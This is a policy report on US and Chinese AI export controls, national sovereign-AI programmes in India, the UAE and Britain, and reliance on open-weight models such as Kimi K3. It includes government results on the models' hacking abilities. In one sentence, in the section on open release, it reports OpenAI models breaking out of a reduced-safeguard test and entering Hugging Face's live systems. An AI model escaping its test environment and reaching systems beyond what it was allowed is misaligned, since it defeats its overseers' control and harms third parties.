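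Officials showed developers the finished scheme on 4 August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covered closed models, but not open ones, with state-of-the-art abilities and national-security risks, and that it defined neither criterion clearly. During the 30-day review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and log everyone who used it. It was unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported that companies were unsure in September how to join. According to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), it was still unclear on 13 October whether the scheme stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

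Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had helped examine Fable 5's safeguards before release. In late September the White House asked the largest developers to stop giving the institute their new models, arguing that American companies' products should go to American testers first. The companies did not object, and Anthropic restricted the institute's access to its next model, Mythos 5.1. By 12 October the US government had reversed its position, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a Russian newspaper's summary of British and American reports.

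The British case may worry allies more than the June order. This time the White House needed no licence requirement or legal ground, because the developers did as it asked. Britain had something to offer in return. In July the British institute and its American counterpart had jointly assessed the hacking abilities of a leading Chinese model, and Washington would have lost a capable partner by shutting Britain out. Whether this led to the reversal is not known.

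In November Commerce issued a public rule, but it covered chips rather than models. Commerce had found that Chinese companies could avoid the ban on buying advanced American chips by renting time on them in other countries. Since 19 November, data centres have needed a licence to use such chips to provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that sales of the chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need licences too, unless the buyer is American-owned. All five countries were in the middle tier of the 2025 rule, so part of that system has returned for them.

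This rule rests on firmer legal ground than Lutnick's letter because Commerce attached the condition to the chips, which are plainly goods, and did not have to call a service an export. It does not restrict someone in São Paulo who uses an American model over the internet. In early December 2026, no published American rule restricted such use by ordinary users in allied countries. Access to the models that developers reserved for selected partners depended on a scheme that foreign governments could not read.

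Congress may yet give Commerce the power that Lutnick assumed in June. The House has passed the remote-access bill (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*), and senators are working on tougher controls of their own. The bill's sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, presented it as a way to stop China from renting American chips. The bill would let Commerce regulate remote access to anything its export rules already cover. The withdrawal of the June order left open whether those rules cover AI models.

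## Sovereign AI programmes

Governments had been paying for their own AI systems for several years before the American order of June 2026. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracks projects that governments back with substantial public money for national ends. Its *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts one project in January 2023 and 184, in 67 countries, by mid-2026. Every model these countries trained from scratch is far behind the frontier, but some countries have gained skills, language tools and a fallback. The costs depend on which parts of an AI system they try to control.

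### The layers and their costs

A state can control some layers of an AI service while relying on foreign suppliers for others. A hospital in Lyon might run an American open-weight model on American chips, in a French-owned data centre and under French privacy law. If Washington stopped exporting chips, the hospital could keep running the model until the chips it already used wore out. A hospital that used a closed American model over the internet could lose access overnight.

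Matching the leading AI developers would cost far more than any other sovereign AI programme. Anton Leicht, who studies the politics of AI at the Carnegie Endowment, estimated in *The Moonshot* (2026) that a group of middle powers would need about $500 billion over four years. He allowed $275 billion to $300 billion for three million advanced chips and the data centres to hold them, $65 billion for staff, and $80 billion for cheaper electricity and other payments to keep the support of voters and industries. Buying existing companies such as Mistral and Cohere would take about $25 billion, and renting computers in the meantime another $25 billion. He warned that his chip figures might be off by a lot, but he was fairly confident of the order of magnitude.

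Market prices give a rough idea of the other layers, to within a factor of ten or so.

| Layer | What control means | Rough cost | What usually stays foreign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Designing and making advanced processors | Tens of billions of dollars, over a decade or more | Chipmaking machines |
| Data centres | Owning the buildings and the processors in them | Nearly $100,000 per installed chip, so hundreds of millions for a national machine and hundreds of billions to match a leading developer | The chips |
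| Training | Building a model from scratch | Tens of millions for a modest model, $500 billion over four years for parity | The chips |
| Inference | Running models on domestic machines | Hundreds of thousands for one server, billions for a whole economy | The chips and often the model |
| Data and law | Deciding where data is stored and which rules apply | Millions to tens of millions | The companies that must obey the rules |
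| Testing | Employing people who can judge other developers' models | Tens of millions a year | Access to the models |

Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of the most advanced models multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a budget that paid for a leading model one year would cover between an eighth and a fortieth of the cost of one three years later. Singh and Sengupta (2025) add in *Sovereign AI* that a state can lose control of a model it already has unless local staff keep retraining and checking it.

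### Who spends and who supplies

CNAS published its sovereign AI index in April 2026 and has since updated it to June. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* shows that ten countries account for about 90 per cent of the disclosed funding, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. Other countries' totals rarely exceed a few hundred million dollars, and 40 per cent of the countries have only one project. The University of Cape Town, for example, is building a shared computing centre for African researchers with a grant of about $4.2 million. The totals include announced funding as well as money governments have already spent, so they probably overstate what exists.

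More than three-fifths of the projects that build computing or models disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partnerships include an American company. American companies therefore take part in about half of the projects. Nvidia, the American chip designer, supplies 45 per cent of the computing projects.

The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 per cent in April to 37 per cent in June. This may overstate any fall in dependence, because some of the rise probably comes from projects too new to have ordered their hardware. For example, the entry for a planned Spanish supercomputer for health research lists only Spanish and EU partners but does not yet specify any chips. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) reports that Nvidia's share was 52 per cent in the April edition. CNAS doubts that any government outside China could soon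 build a computing project without American technology.

### India

India has eleven projects in the index, more than any other country. In March 2024 its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.2 billion) over five years. Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models* reports that the government planned to pay 40 per cent of the computing bill for most users, and all of it for a few companies building general-purpose models.

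Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, received the largest subsidy. Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs* puts it at 98.68 crore rupees, about $11 million, for six months' use of 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips. Running continuously for that time at 40 per cent of their peak speed, the chips would perform about 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a quarter of the Californian threshold for a frontier model. By the time Sarvam launched its models in February 2026, the mission had paid out only 111 crore rupees in chip subsidies, according to New Kerala's *Sarvam AI Launches 30B & 105B Models, Claims Edge Over Global Rivals*. That was about 1 per cent of the mission's budget, and nearly nine-tenths of the money paid out went to Sarvam.

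Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) gives independent scores on an index that combines many tests. The larger model, with about 105 billion parameters, scored 18 in April, when the best American models were in the high fifties. Four open-weight models of similar size scored between 22 and 33. Sarvam's model often gave false answers instead of declining to answer, and it completed 1.5 per cent of a set of hard programming tasks, against 20.5 per cent for a Chinese model of its class. But Sarvam's previous model, adapted from one of Mistral's, scored 8, and the new one uses less computing per answer than its rivals. The index tests models in English, so it does not measure ability in Indian languages, which is Sarvam's main selling point.

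*India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* (Kanchwala) reports that Sarvam claims its November upgrade performs about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheap models, and that Sarvam charges 25 rupees (less than 30 US cents) per million tokens (word fragments) of output. Sarvam also plans a model with more than a trillion parameters.

Private investors have put much more into Sarvam than the state has. CNA's *Indian AI model developer Sarvam raises US$234 million* (2026) reports that the Indian technology company HCLTech supplied $150 million of that sum, in a deal that valued Sarvam at $1.5 billion. The government was to take 1 to 2 per cent of Sarvam in return for the subsidised computing, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission*.

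Sarvam's continuing dependence on foreign technology embarrassed the company in November. Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reports a warning by Sarvam co-founder Vivek Raghavan. Two days later, Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026) described public anger at the company for selling access to Chinese models. The government replied that it had subsidised the development of Indian models and that Sarvam's commercial services were a separate matter. Sarvam said it ran those services on chips it had bought with private money, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026).

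The service does give customers some control, because Chinese models running on computers in India would keep working if Beijing objected. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan argued that the anger was legitimate but missed a larger problem, which was that the government had chosen a few companies to support without building the industry they would need around them.

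### The United Arab Emirates

The Emirates have a small population but plenty of money and energy. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research body in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B, which was briefly among the strongest open-weight models in the world. The institute trained it on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon. Its later models have been much smaller. One from January 2026, with 7 billion parameters, scored 16 on the Artificial Analysis index, close to the score of a Sarvam model fifteen times its size. The institute now seems to be competing on efficiency rather than scale.

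The country's largest project is a campus of data centres in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The Emirati and American governments announced it during President Trump's visit in May 2025. The Emirati company G42 builds the campus, and American companies operate the data centres. In return, the Emirates promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home, and to tighten their rules against passing on American technology. G42 had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

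Leicht, in *The Awareness Gap*, considered the Emirati chip deal the only serious AI diplomacy by a middle power up to that point. He thought the immediate reason the Trump administration withdrew the 2025 rule on chip exports was that the deal would have broken it. The Emirates wanted to buy chips and had cheap energy to run them, and Washington changed its policy to make the sale.

According to reports at the time, however, American companies would get about four-fifths of the campus's chips and the Emirati company G42 the rest. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips for G42, with security and reporting requirements. At Leicht's ratio of chips to power, 35,000 chips would draw about 65 megawatts, little more than 1 per cent of the campus's planned capacity.

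The government also has a cloud service for its own work, which Oracle operates in Abu Dhabi. The CNAS index lists it at $3.54 billion, with just over 4,000 Nvidia chips. At Leicht's price per chip, a cluster of that size would cost around $400 million, so the listed budget must cover much more than the computers.

Hosting computers domestically protects data from foreign courts and keeps a service running if cables fail. It would not have helped an Emirati using Fable 5 in June, because Lutnick's letter restricted access by foreign nationals wherever the computers were. An American company running a data centre in Abu Dhabi would have had to obey the letter.

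The Emirates have also started to sell what they learned. Joshi describes a February 2026 agreement for G42 and an Emirati university to set up a supercomputer in India with the American chip company Cerebras. Emirati money will pay for it, and Indian rules will govern the data. India gains a second foreign supplier, but both suppliers use American chips.

### The United Kingdom

DeepMind, one of the world's leading AI developers, has its headquarters in London, but Google has owned it since 2014. The British state has funded public computers, small companies and testing. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, British public bodies committed $1.6 billion to AI contracts between 2013 and 2024, more than any other European country. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) puts the capital spending of five American companies above $700 billion for 2026 alone, or more than $1.9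 billion a day.

Isambard-AI, the UK's largest public AI computer, opened fully in Bristol in July 2025. It cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. Helios, a smaller Polish machine in the CNAS index, runs mostly on the same chip and draws 317 kilowatts for 440 chips, or 0.72 kilowatts each. At that rate, Isambard-AI's chips draw about 4 megawatts, and cooling brings the total to around 5 megawatts.

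Companies are now bringing clusters of a gigawatt or more into use, so one frontier cluster draws about 200 times as much power as Isambard. At 40 per cent of its peak speed and with no other users, Isambard would need about eighteen months to train a model at the Californian threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A one-gigawatt cluster of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips would need about two days. Training at lower numerical precision could halve both times without changing the ratio.

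By Leicht's account, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent a single computing cluster from another company. A week of that rent would pay for Isambard, the UK's public AI supercomputer. The UK government plans to expand public AI computing twentyfold by 2030, which would bring it to less than a tenth of the capacity of one such cluster.

Researchers use Isambard for work on drugs, climate and materials. It was never meant to produce a rival to Claude or Gemini, so judging it by that standard is a little unfair. University College London and Nvidia used it to adapt one of Nvidia's open-weight models to Welsh, so even the Welsh model was built from an American model on American hardware. General rankings mostly test English, so they are a poor measure of how well that model serves its purpose.

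The UK government's Sovereign AI Unit, set up in 2025 with up to £500 million, backs British companies and data sets. One early project, OpenBind, produces data on how drug molecules attach to proteins. A company that used such data to develop a medicine could sell the medicine worldwide, whichever country's AI model it had used. The unit therefore funds things that other countries lack rather than a model that would have to compete with better ones.

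Britain's strongest asset is probably its testing staff. The AI Security Institute costs tens of millions of pounds a year, far less than a frontier model, and its work with American officials gave Britain something to offer when Washington tried to cut off its access in September. But that episode also showed that the institute depends on developers handing over their models.

### Beside Brazil's computer reserve and PARAM

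India's supercomputer programme and Brazil's reserved market both produced engineers who could build the next machine, and the AI programmes have done the same. Sarvam's founders came from AI4Bharat, an Indian research group that worked on local languages. About nine months after releasing a model adapted from a French one, their company launched models it had trained from scratch.

Local-language tools are a newer kind of gain. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a model Swiss institutions had trained from scratch. CNAS reports that the adapted model translates confidential documents better than one of Meta's models, although Apertus is well behind the frontier in general ability. Such a model is useful to a canton that cannot send its files abroad, even if better ones exist.

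Sovereign AI programmes have not caught up with the leaders. Developers who learn from the leaders' published models stay a step behind, as Brazil's copiers of foreign computers did. C-DAC could turn to ordinary processors, but AI developers cannot, because a large model needs thousands of the advanced processors that Washington restricts.

Brazil also forced domestic customers to buy local computers. Most of today's programmes subsidise a domestic model but let banks and factories use a better foreign one, so the cost falls on taxpayers and is easier to see than it was in Brazil.

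South Korea has gone further and made companies compete for the subsidy, much as it once tied cheap credit to exports. It chose five teams in 2025 to build national models and dropped two after a first review in January 2026. One of the two was the team of Naver, Korea's largest internet company, whose entry had reused part of a Chinese model. A team led by SK Telecom survived. It had trained a 519-billion-parameter model in about 73 days on up to 1,536 Nvidia chips, which the company bought itself.

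### Sovereignty as a product

Technology companies are meeting this demand by selling "sovereign" data centres, cloud services and language models. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) argues that this lets the sellers decide what sovereignty means. The American government now makes a similar offer. According to Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026), partners would choose how their systems work and what rules apply, while the chips, leading models and cloud services would stay American. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the American policy institute IAPS, found that India used "sovereignty" to mean home-grown capability, while France used it to mean independence from concentrated power.

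Yew and colleagues compare the companies selling sovereign AI with the American and British oil companies that worked in the Middle East for much of the twentieth century. The oil companies signed contracts called concessions, which gave them exclusive rights over large areas of land. The host country was sovereign on paper, but the company controlled production and knew far more about the business. Yew and colleagues want governments to measure how much technology a sovereign AI contract actually transfers and to track where their data goes. In the 1970s, UNCTAD's negotiators had also wanted governments to measure how much technology their contracts transferred.

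The comparison is less useful as a guide to what governments could do about it. Oil states eventually took the concessions back, and the oil was still in the ground when the companies left. Iran tried in 1951, but its production nearly stopped when British technicians left and the large companies refused to buy its oil. By the 1970s the exporters had more trained staff and more customers, and several nationalised their oil successfully.

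A government that seized a foreign data centre would get chips that go out of date within a few years, and it would have no way to buy replacements. Any closed models the operator ran there would probably stop working too. Yew and colleagues accept part of this difference from oil, because oil companies came to extract something the host country had, whereas AI companies offer to supply something it lacks, though they suspect that data may be the resource now flowing out. Even so, a host country has much less to hold on to than Saudi Arabia had, which makes the terms of the original contract more important.

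Some of what the companies sell is still worth buying. A sovereign cloud may protect a customer's data, and a government that wants only that protection has no reason to pay for a domestic model. The mistake is to believe that the cloud also protects the government against being cut off.

### Is a trailing model worth having?

Leicht's *Import Imperatives* makes the most sustained case against national models. Leicht agrees that access to the best AI matters a great deal, because companies with weaker models could lose to foreign rivals and governments could struggle against attackers with stronger ones. But he argues that a second-rate national model is a poor use of money because it does not solve these problems. The leaders are adding computing power faster than any middle power plans to, and a middle power has little hope of closing the gap with a cheaper method, since the leaders can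 search for one too, with more computers.

His main worry is that such a programme will fail slowly. A government that has spent a few hundred million on a national champion hears that things are going well and puts off harder decisions. It may also push its own offices and companies to use the champion's inferior product, as he says France has done with video calls. Brazil's reserved market for computers, which raised costs for other industries, supports his argument.

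He would have governments put their effort into imports instead. They would negotiate long-term agreements with several foreign developers, covering prices, data and guaranteed capacity, and keep enough domestic computing for their most sensitive work. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that middle powers can lead in putting AI to use in their economies and governments. Ball had worked on AI in the Trump White House, and Leicht had just co-written a report on how Washington could sell more AI to its allies. Their advice suits American exporters, though that doesn't make it wrong.

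The June order made Leicht more doubtful about imports but no more supportive of modest national models. In *The Moonshot* he argued that if Washington withholds the best models, being second does not help, and if it doesn't, importing is cheaper. He presented his $500 billion project as the only real alternative and predicted that governments would not pay for it. By July, according to an interview published by Reed, he thought allied democracies should build frontier models together.

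Features and Targets' *Against Comparative Advantage* argues that middle powers cannot simply specialise in something else and buy their AI from others. Access to American models is not guaranteed, and a country without the best models could lose whole industries in markets where a small lead in ability wins most of the customers. But this argument only supports having frontier AI, and a model that scores 18 is not at the frontier.

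A trailing model is easier to justify as cover for short, partial interruptions in access. Leicht treats access as either open or locked, but in June foreign users lost two models for less than three weeks and kept the older ones. A tax office that had lost its supplier could go on sorting letters and answering routine questions with a model like Sarvam's, though such a model could not replace one that finds software flaws. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) similarly treats sovereignty as influence over how a country uses AI rather than independence from foreign suppliers.

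Leicht accepts some of this. He would let governments support trailing developers if the support was limited and did not get in the way of imports, and he thinks Europe could keep Mistral as a shared fallback. India's $11 million for Sarvam seems to fit his conditions. At that price the direct waste is small, but the danger is that ministers think they have bought independence. His objection applies much more strongly to programmes that cost billions or force customers to use the result.

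A government could also get a fallback without a national programme by downloading a stronger foreign model for free and running it on its own computers, as Sarvam's customers have begun to do. The case for training a model at home then depends on the staff it trains, the languages it covers, and the chance that foreign developers will one day stop giving their models away.

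## Reliance on open-weight models

Foreign developers already release many of their models for free. Woodward and Rogoyski note that American companies such as Meta pioneered open weights and that Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead. A downloaded model keeps working whatever its supplier does, but running it takes expensive computers, and nobody has promised to keep releasing new ones.

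### What a download contains

Moonshot, a company in Beijing, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights later that month. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes a model of 2.8 trillion parameters that handles images as well as text and can take in about a million tokens at once. Moonshot also published a technical report, so engineers elsewhere can study the design, but not how Moonshot trained the model. NVIDIA's page for the model lists the size of the training data, and how Moonshot collected and labelled it, as "Undisclosed". Downloading the model also does not provide staff who know how to keep a long training run going on thousands of chips.

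In the 1970s many developing countries bought turnkey plants, which a foreign contractor designed, built and handed over ready to run. The owner of a turnkey fertiliser plant could make fertiliser but often had to go back to the contractor for spare parts or a second plant. The draft UN code covered the know-how for installing and running such plants, but not the sale of goods alone. Model weights are more like the plant than the know-how. But they serve their owner better than most plants did, because the owner can copy them for free, never needs spare parts and can retrain them on its own documents. Engineers also learn by adapting them, as Sarvam's did.

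The terms are also far better than those of the contracts UNCTAD's negotiators complained about. Moonshot AI's licence lets anyone copy, modify and sell K3, and has no export ban, grant-back clause or limit on research. A ministry that uses K3 only internally faces no commercial conditions, but a company that sells access to K3 needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once its group takes in more than $20 million in any twelve months. If the ministry asked the national telephone company to host K3 for hospitals and schools, the company would probably need Moonshot's consent, which would again give a foreign supplier a say. The licence also disclaims all warranties, whereas the draft code would have obliged sellers to warn buyers of known health and safety risks.

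### How far open models trail

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in months, by taking an open model's score on a test and finding how much earlier a closed model first reached it. *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, collects several of Epoch's measurements. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published its own for hacking ability.

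| Published | Source | What the test measured | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

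These figures show no clear trend, since AISI and Epoch use different tests of hacking and the lag in general ability barely changed. Open models seem to trail further in specialised skills than in general ability. A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in performance. On the furniture test, the best score rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, so at that pace a seven-month lag is a gap of about 36 percentage points.

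All of these measurements compare open models with closed ones that companies have released. In November 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that their staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. If the companies did so, the measured gap could shrink while the real one grew, because open models would be catching up with public models that were no longer improving.

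### The British and American tests of Kimi K3

A week after K3's launch, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They compared K3 with the strongest American models and with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI had judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out.

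One test measured how far models got towards a working attack when given each of 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

In the other test, each model had to break into a simulated company network of about 20 machines, in 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven out of ten. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reported in March that no public model could finish a simulated attack of this kind.

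The network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so the result does not show that K3 could break into a well-run company. The testers also ran only a few tests, all on hacking, so the results are little guide to how well K3 would draft a letter or summarise a budget.

The comparison probably understates K3's value to a foreign customer. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get these models with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. A security team in an allied country that wanted to test its own network might therefore have got more help from K3 than from a stronger American model that refused the request, although K3 would have given criminals the same help.

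### Running Kimi K3 in a ministry

A ministry in Jakarta that wanted to run Moonshot's K3 on its own computers would need to store a 1.56-terabyte file. Most of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about four bits each, and Moonshot stores the rest more precisely. The file would fit on an ordinary external hard drive, but to answer questions at a useful speed, the computers would have to hold all of it in the fast memory of their AI chips.

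Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip, has 141 gigabytes of this memory. Twelve would hold the weights but leave little room for anything else. The chips usually come in servers of eight, so the ministry would need two servers. A single server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips would also be enough, and Moonshot's page lists one that Dell sells.

A user who ran K3 on sixteen H200 chips posted the results on Moonshot AI's page on Hugging Face, an American website where developers share models. The weights took up about 103 gigabytes of each chip's memory. The remaining memory could hold about 309,000 tokens for requests in progress, less than a third of the longest single request K3 can accept. When handling 54 requests at once, the system produced 147 tokens a second in total, and half of the answers took a minute or more.

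At that speed the two servers would produce about 4.2 million tokens in an eight-hour day. If each official made ten requests a day, and each answer took 1,000 tokens including the model's reasoning, the pair could serve about 420 people. A ministry of 5,000 would need twelve pairs, or 192 chips. At Leicht's figure of nearly $100,000 per installed chip, that would cost up to $19 million. The cost might be much lower, since the user's output was still rising at 54 requests and newer chips run K3 faster. But the calculation ignores peaks in demand, which would require more chips. Yotta Labs (2026), which rents out AI chips, reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for regular service. For a whole government and its critical infrastructure, Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of running open models at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

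The ministry would also need engineers. The user first tried another common program for serving models, but it loaded 130 gigabytes onto each chip instead of 98. That left too little free memory, and adding chips did not help. The program that worked still needed two fixes.

The ministry could not use the model's weights without the chips to run them. It could rent chips from a data centre in Indonesia, but not from an American cloud company if it wanted protection against an American order. Buying its own chips would normally require an American licence under the rule the Commerce Department issued in November. Washington would decide whether the ministry could run a model that a Chinese company had supplied for free. The ministry would gain most from the weights if it bought its chips before it needed them.

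### Beijing's controls

Beijing cannot recall Kimi K3, but it could stop companies from publishing later versions. In early July 2026, Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to their most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). On 17 July, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation". Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that he promised to work with Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia through a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

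Webster (2026) concluded in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing had not decided how to balance open source with "security and controllability". Xi had spoken in favour of both, though some listeners took the line on open source in his speech as settling the matter.

On 16 October, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in large models, agents and computing clusters. The notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), exempts technology already public through open-source release or academic papers. The ministries invited comments until 15 November, but an interim registration rule applied immediately. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer or license a listed technology abroad, giving the recipient, country, intended use and expected price.

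The commerce ministry explained the draft to the state news agency Xinhua (2026). Most AI technology would stay free to export, and developers who publish restricted technology openly would get licences almost automatically. Installing a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad would count as an export, but letting foreigners use it over the internet would not. The American order in June was almost the reverse, since it treated use over the internet as an export. The Chinese distinction is unhelpful for a government worried about losing access, because it would require a licence for an installed copy that China could never recall but not for a service that China could cut off at any time. Installed copies would not need a licence if the developer had published the weights.

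According to Xinhua's partial list of the technologies covered, Beijing would ban the export of AI methods for generating malicious code and require licences for AI-assisted searches for software flaws. K3 can already do some of both. The draft's effect on open models will therefore depend on whether officials apply these entries to general models that are good at hacking.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presented the draft as part of China's rivalry with Washington, but the commerce ministry said it was routine and not aimed at any particular country. On 22 October a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) concluded that Beijing wants to keep control over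 how its technology spreads abroad, not to stop it. Catherine Thorbecke argued similarly in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was not shutting off the supply but was making clear that it could.

Companies may also stop releasing weights for commercial reasons. Alibaba published the weights of many of its Qwen models but not those of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025. Companies can later reverse such choices, and Tunguz (2026), an American investor, counted Alibaba's much larger Qwen 3.8 among the open releases he expected that summer. Middle powers have little say in these decisions, and no Chinese developer has promised to release the weights of another model.

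### American moves against Chinese models

Washington cannot stop Chinese companies from publishing models, but it can discourage people from using them. In July, reports circulated that the administration was considering restricting access to Chinese open-weight models. On 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of these models, naming Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) reports that the chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

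These recommendations are not binding, and a law based on them would not directly apply to the ministry in Jakarta. But American companies run Hugging Face and the largest cloud services, so restrictions on those companies would make Chinese models harder to find and rent. Washington could also make giving up Chinese models a condition of buying chips, much as G42 removed Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested in it. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store lawful copies of the weights rather than rely on any website to keep offering them.

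The committee chairs also wanted the United States to build up its own open models, which would add to the supply. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, released Inkling on 15 July. It has 975 billion parameters and a standard open-source licence without K3's conditions on large companies. Europe has Mistral, which has published the weights of many of its models, and the Swiss institutions behind Apertus. Neither Washington nor Beijing could cut off the whole supply alone. If both stopped their developers from releasing weights, new open models would have to come from Europe and other middle powers, whose models are some way behind.

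### The dispute over open release

Woodward and Rogoyski describe two public letters prompted by the July reports. On 22 July the Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and companies, asked the White House science office and the Commerce Department to base safeguards on what a model can do and who uses it, rather than on whether its weights are public. It accepted stricter rules for government systems that use models controlled or operated by a foreign adversary, but not for publicly available weights that an American company runs itself. That distinction would suit middle powers too, because a foreign company can cut off their access to a model it hosts but not to a copy they run themselves.

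Two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face and others signed a statement arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The leading developers of closed models did not sign at first, and OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week. Both sides had a financial interest, since open models compete with what OpenAI and Anthropic sell, while Nvidia sells chips to companies that run them. Tunguz calculated that the cheapest open model cost about 90 per cent less to use than OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

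There is a case against publishing weights whatever the companies' motives. Once weights are public, anyone can train the safeguards out of them, and the developer can no longer fix a mistake by withdrawing the model, as Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. In October Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

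Defenders use open models as well. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test the company was running with reduced safeguards and got into Hugging Face's live systems. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, thought this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

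Papadatos's point about speed seems right, and the Firefox result supports it. Criminals can already download K3, so some of the benefits and harms would be the same whether or not a ministry kept a copy. Storing open models therefore adds little risk for a middle power, and the dispute matters mainly because it may end the supply. The argument for stopping the release of open models gets stronger as they get better at hacking, so governments that hope to defend themselves with these models should expect the supply to be least reliable when the models become good enough for defence.

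### How long stored weights keep their value

Unlike the fuel at Tarapur, a stored model is not used up. If K3 can summarise a tax file today, it will summarise one just as well in five years, though staff will have to supply any laws passed in the meantime. For such routine work, stored weights should remain useful as long as the ministry has chips to run them.

Stored weights lose value much faster where the ministry has an opponent. Woodward and Rogoyski think an older model can still sort security alerts, review code and decide which flaws to fix first, and they call such a model "a floor, not parity". If a government stored the best open model today and no new open models were released, its model would start about half a year behind the public frontier and be eighteen months behind a year later. The National Cyber Security Centre found that the best model of early 2026 completed nearly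 six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best model of eighteen months earlier. At that pace, anyone with a current model would badly outmatch the government's defenders. Stored weights are therefore worth least when there is a large gap between the best systems and the open or cheap ones, which Winter-Levy calls the frontier premium.

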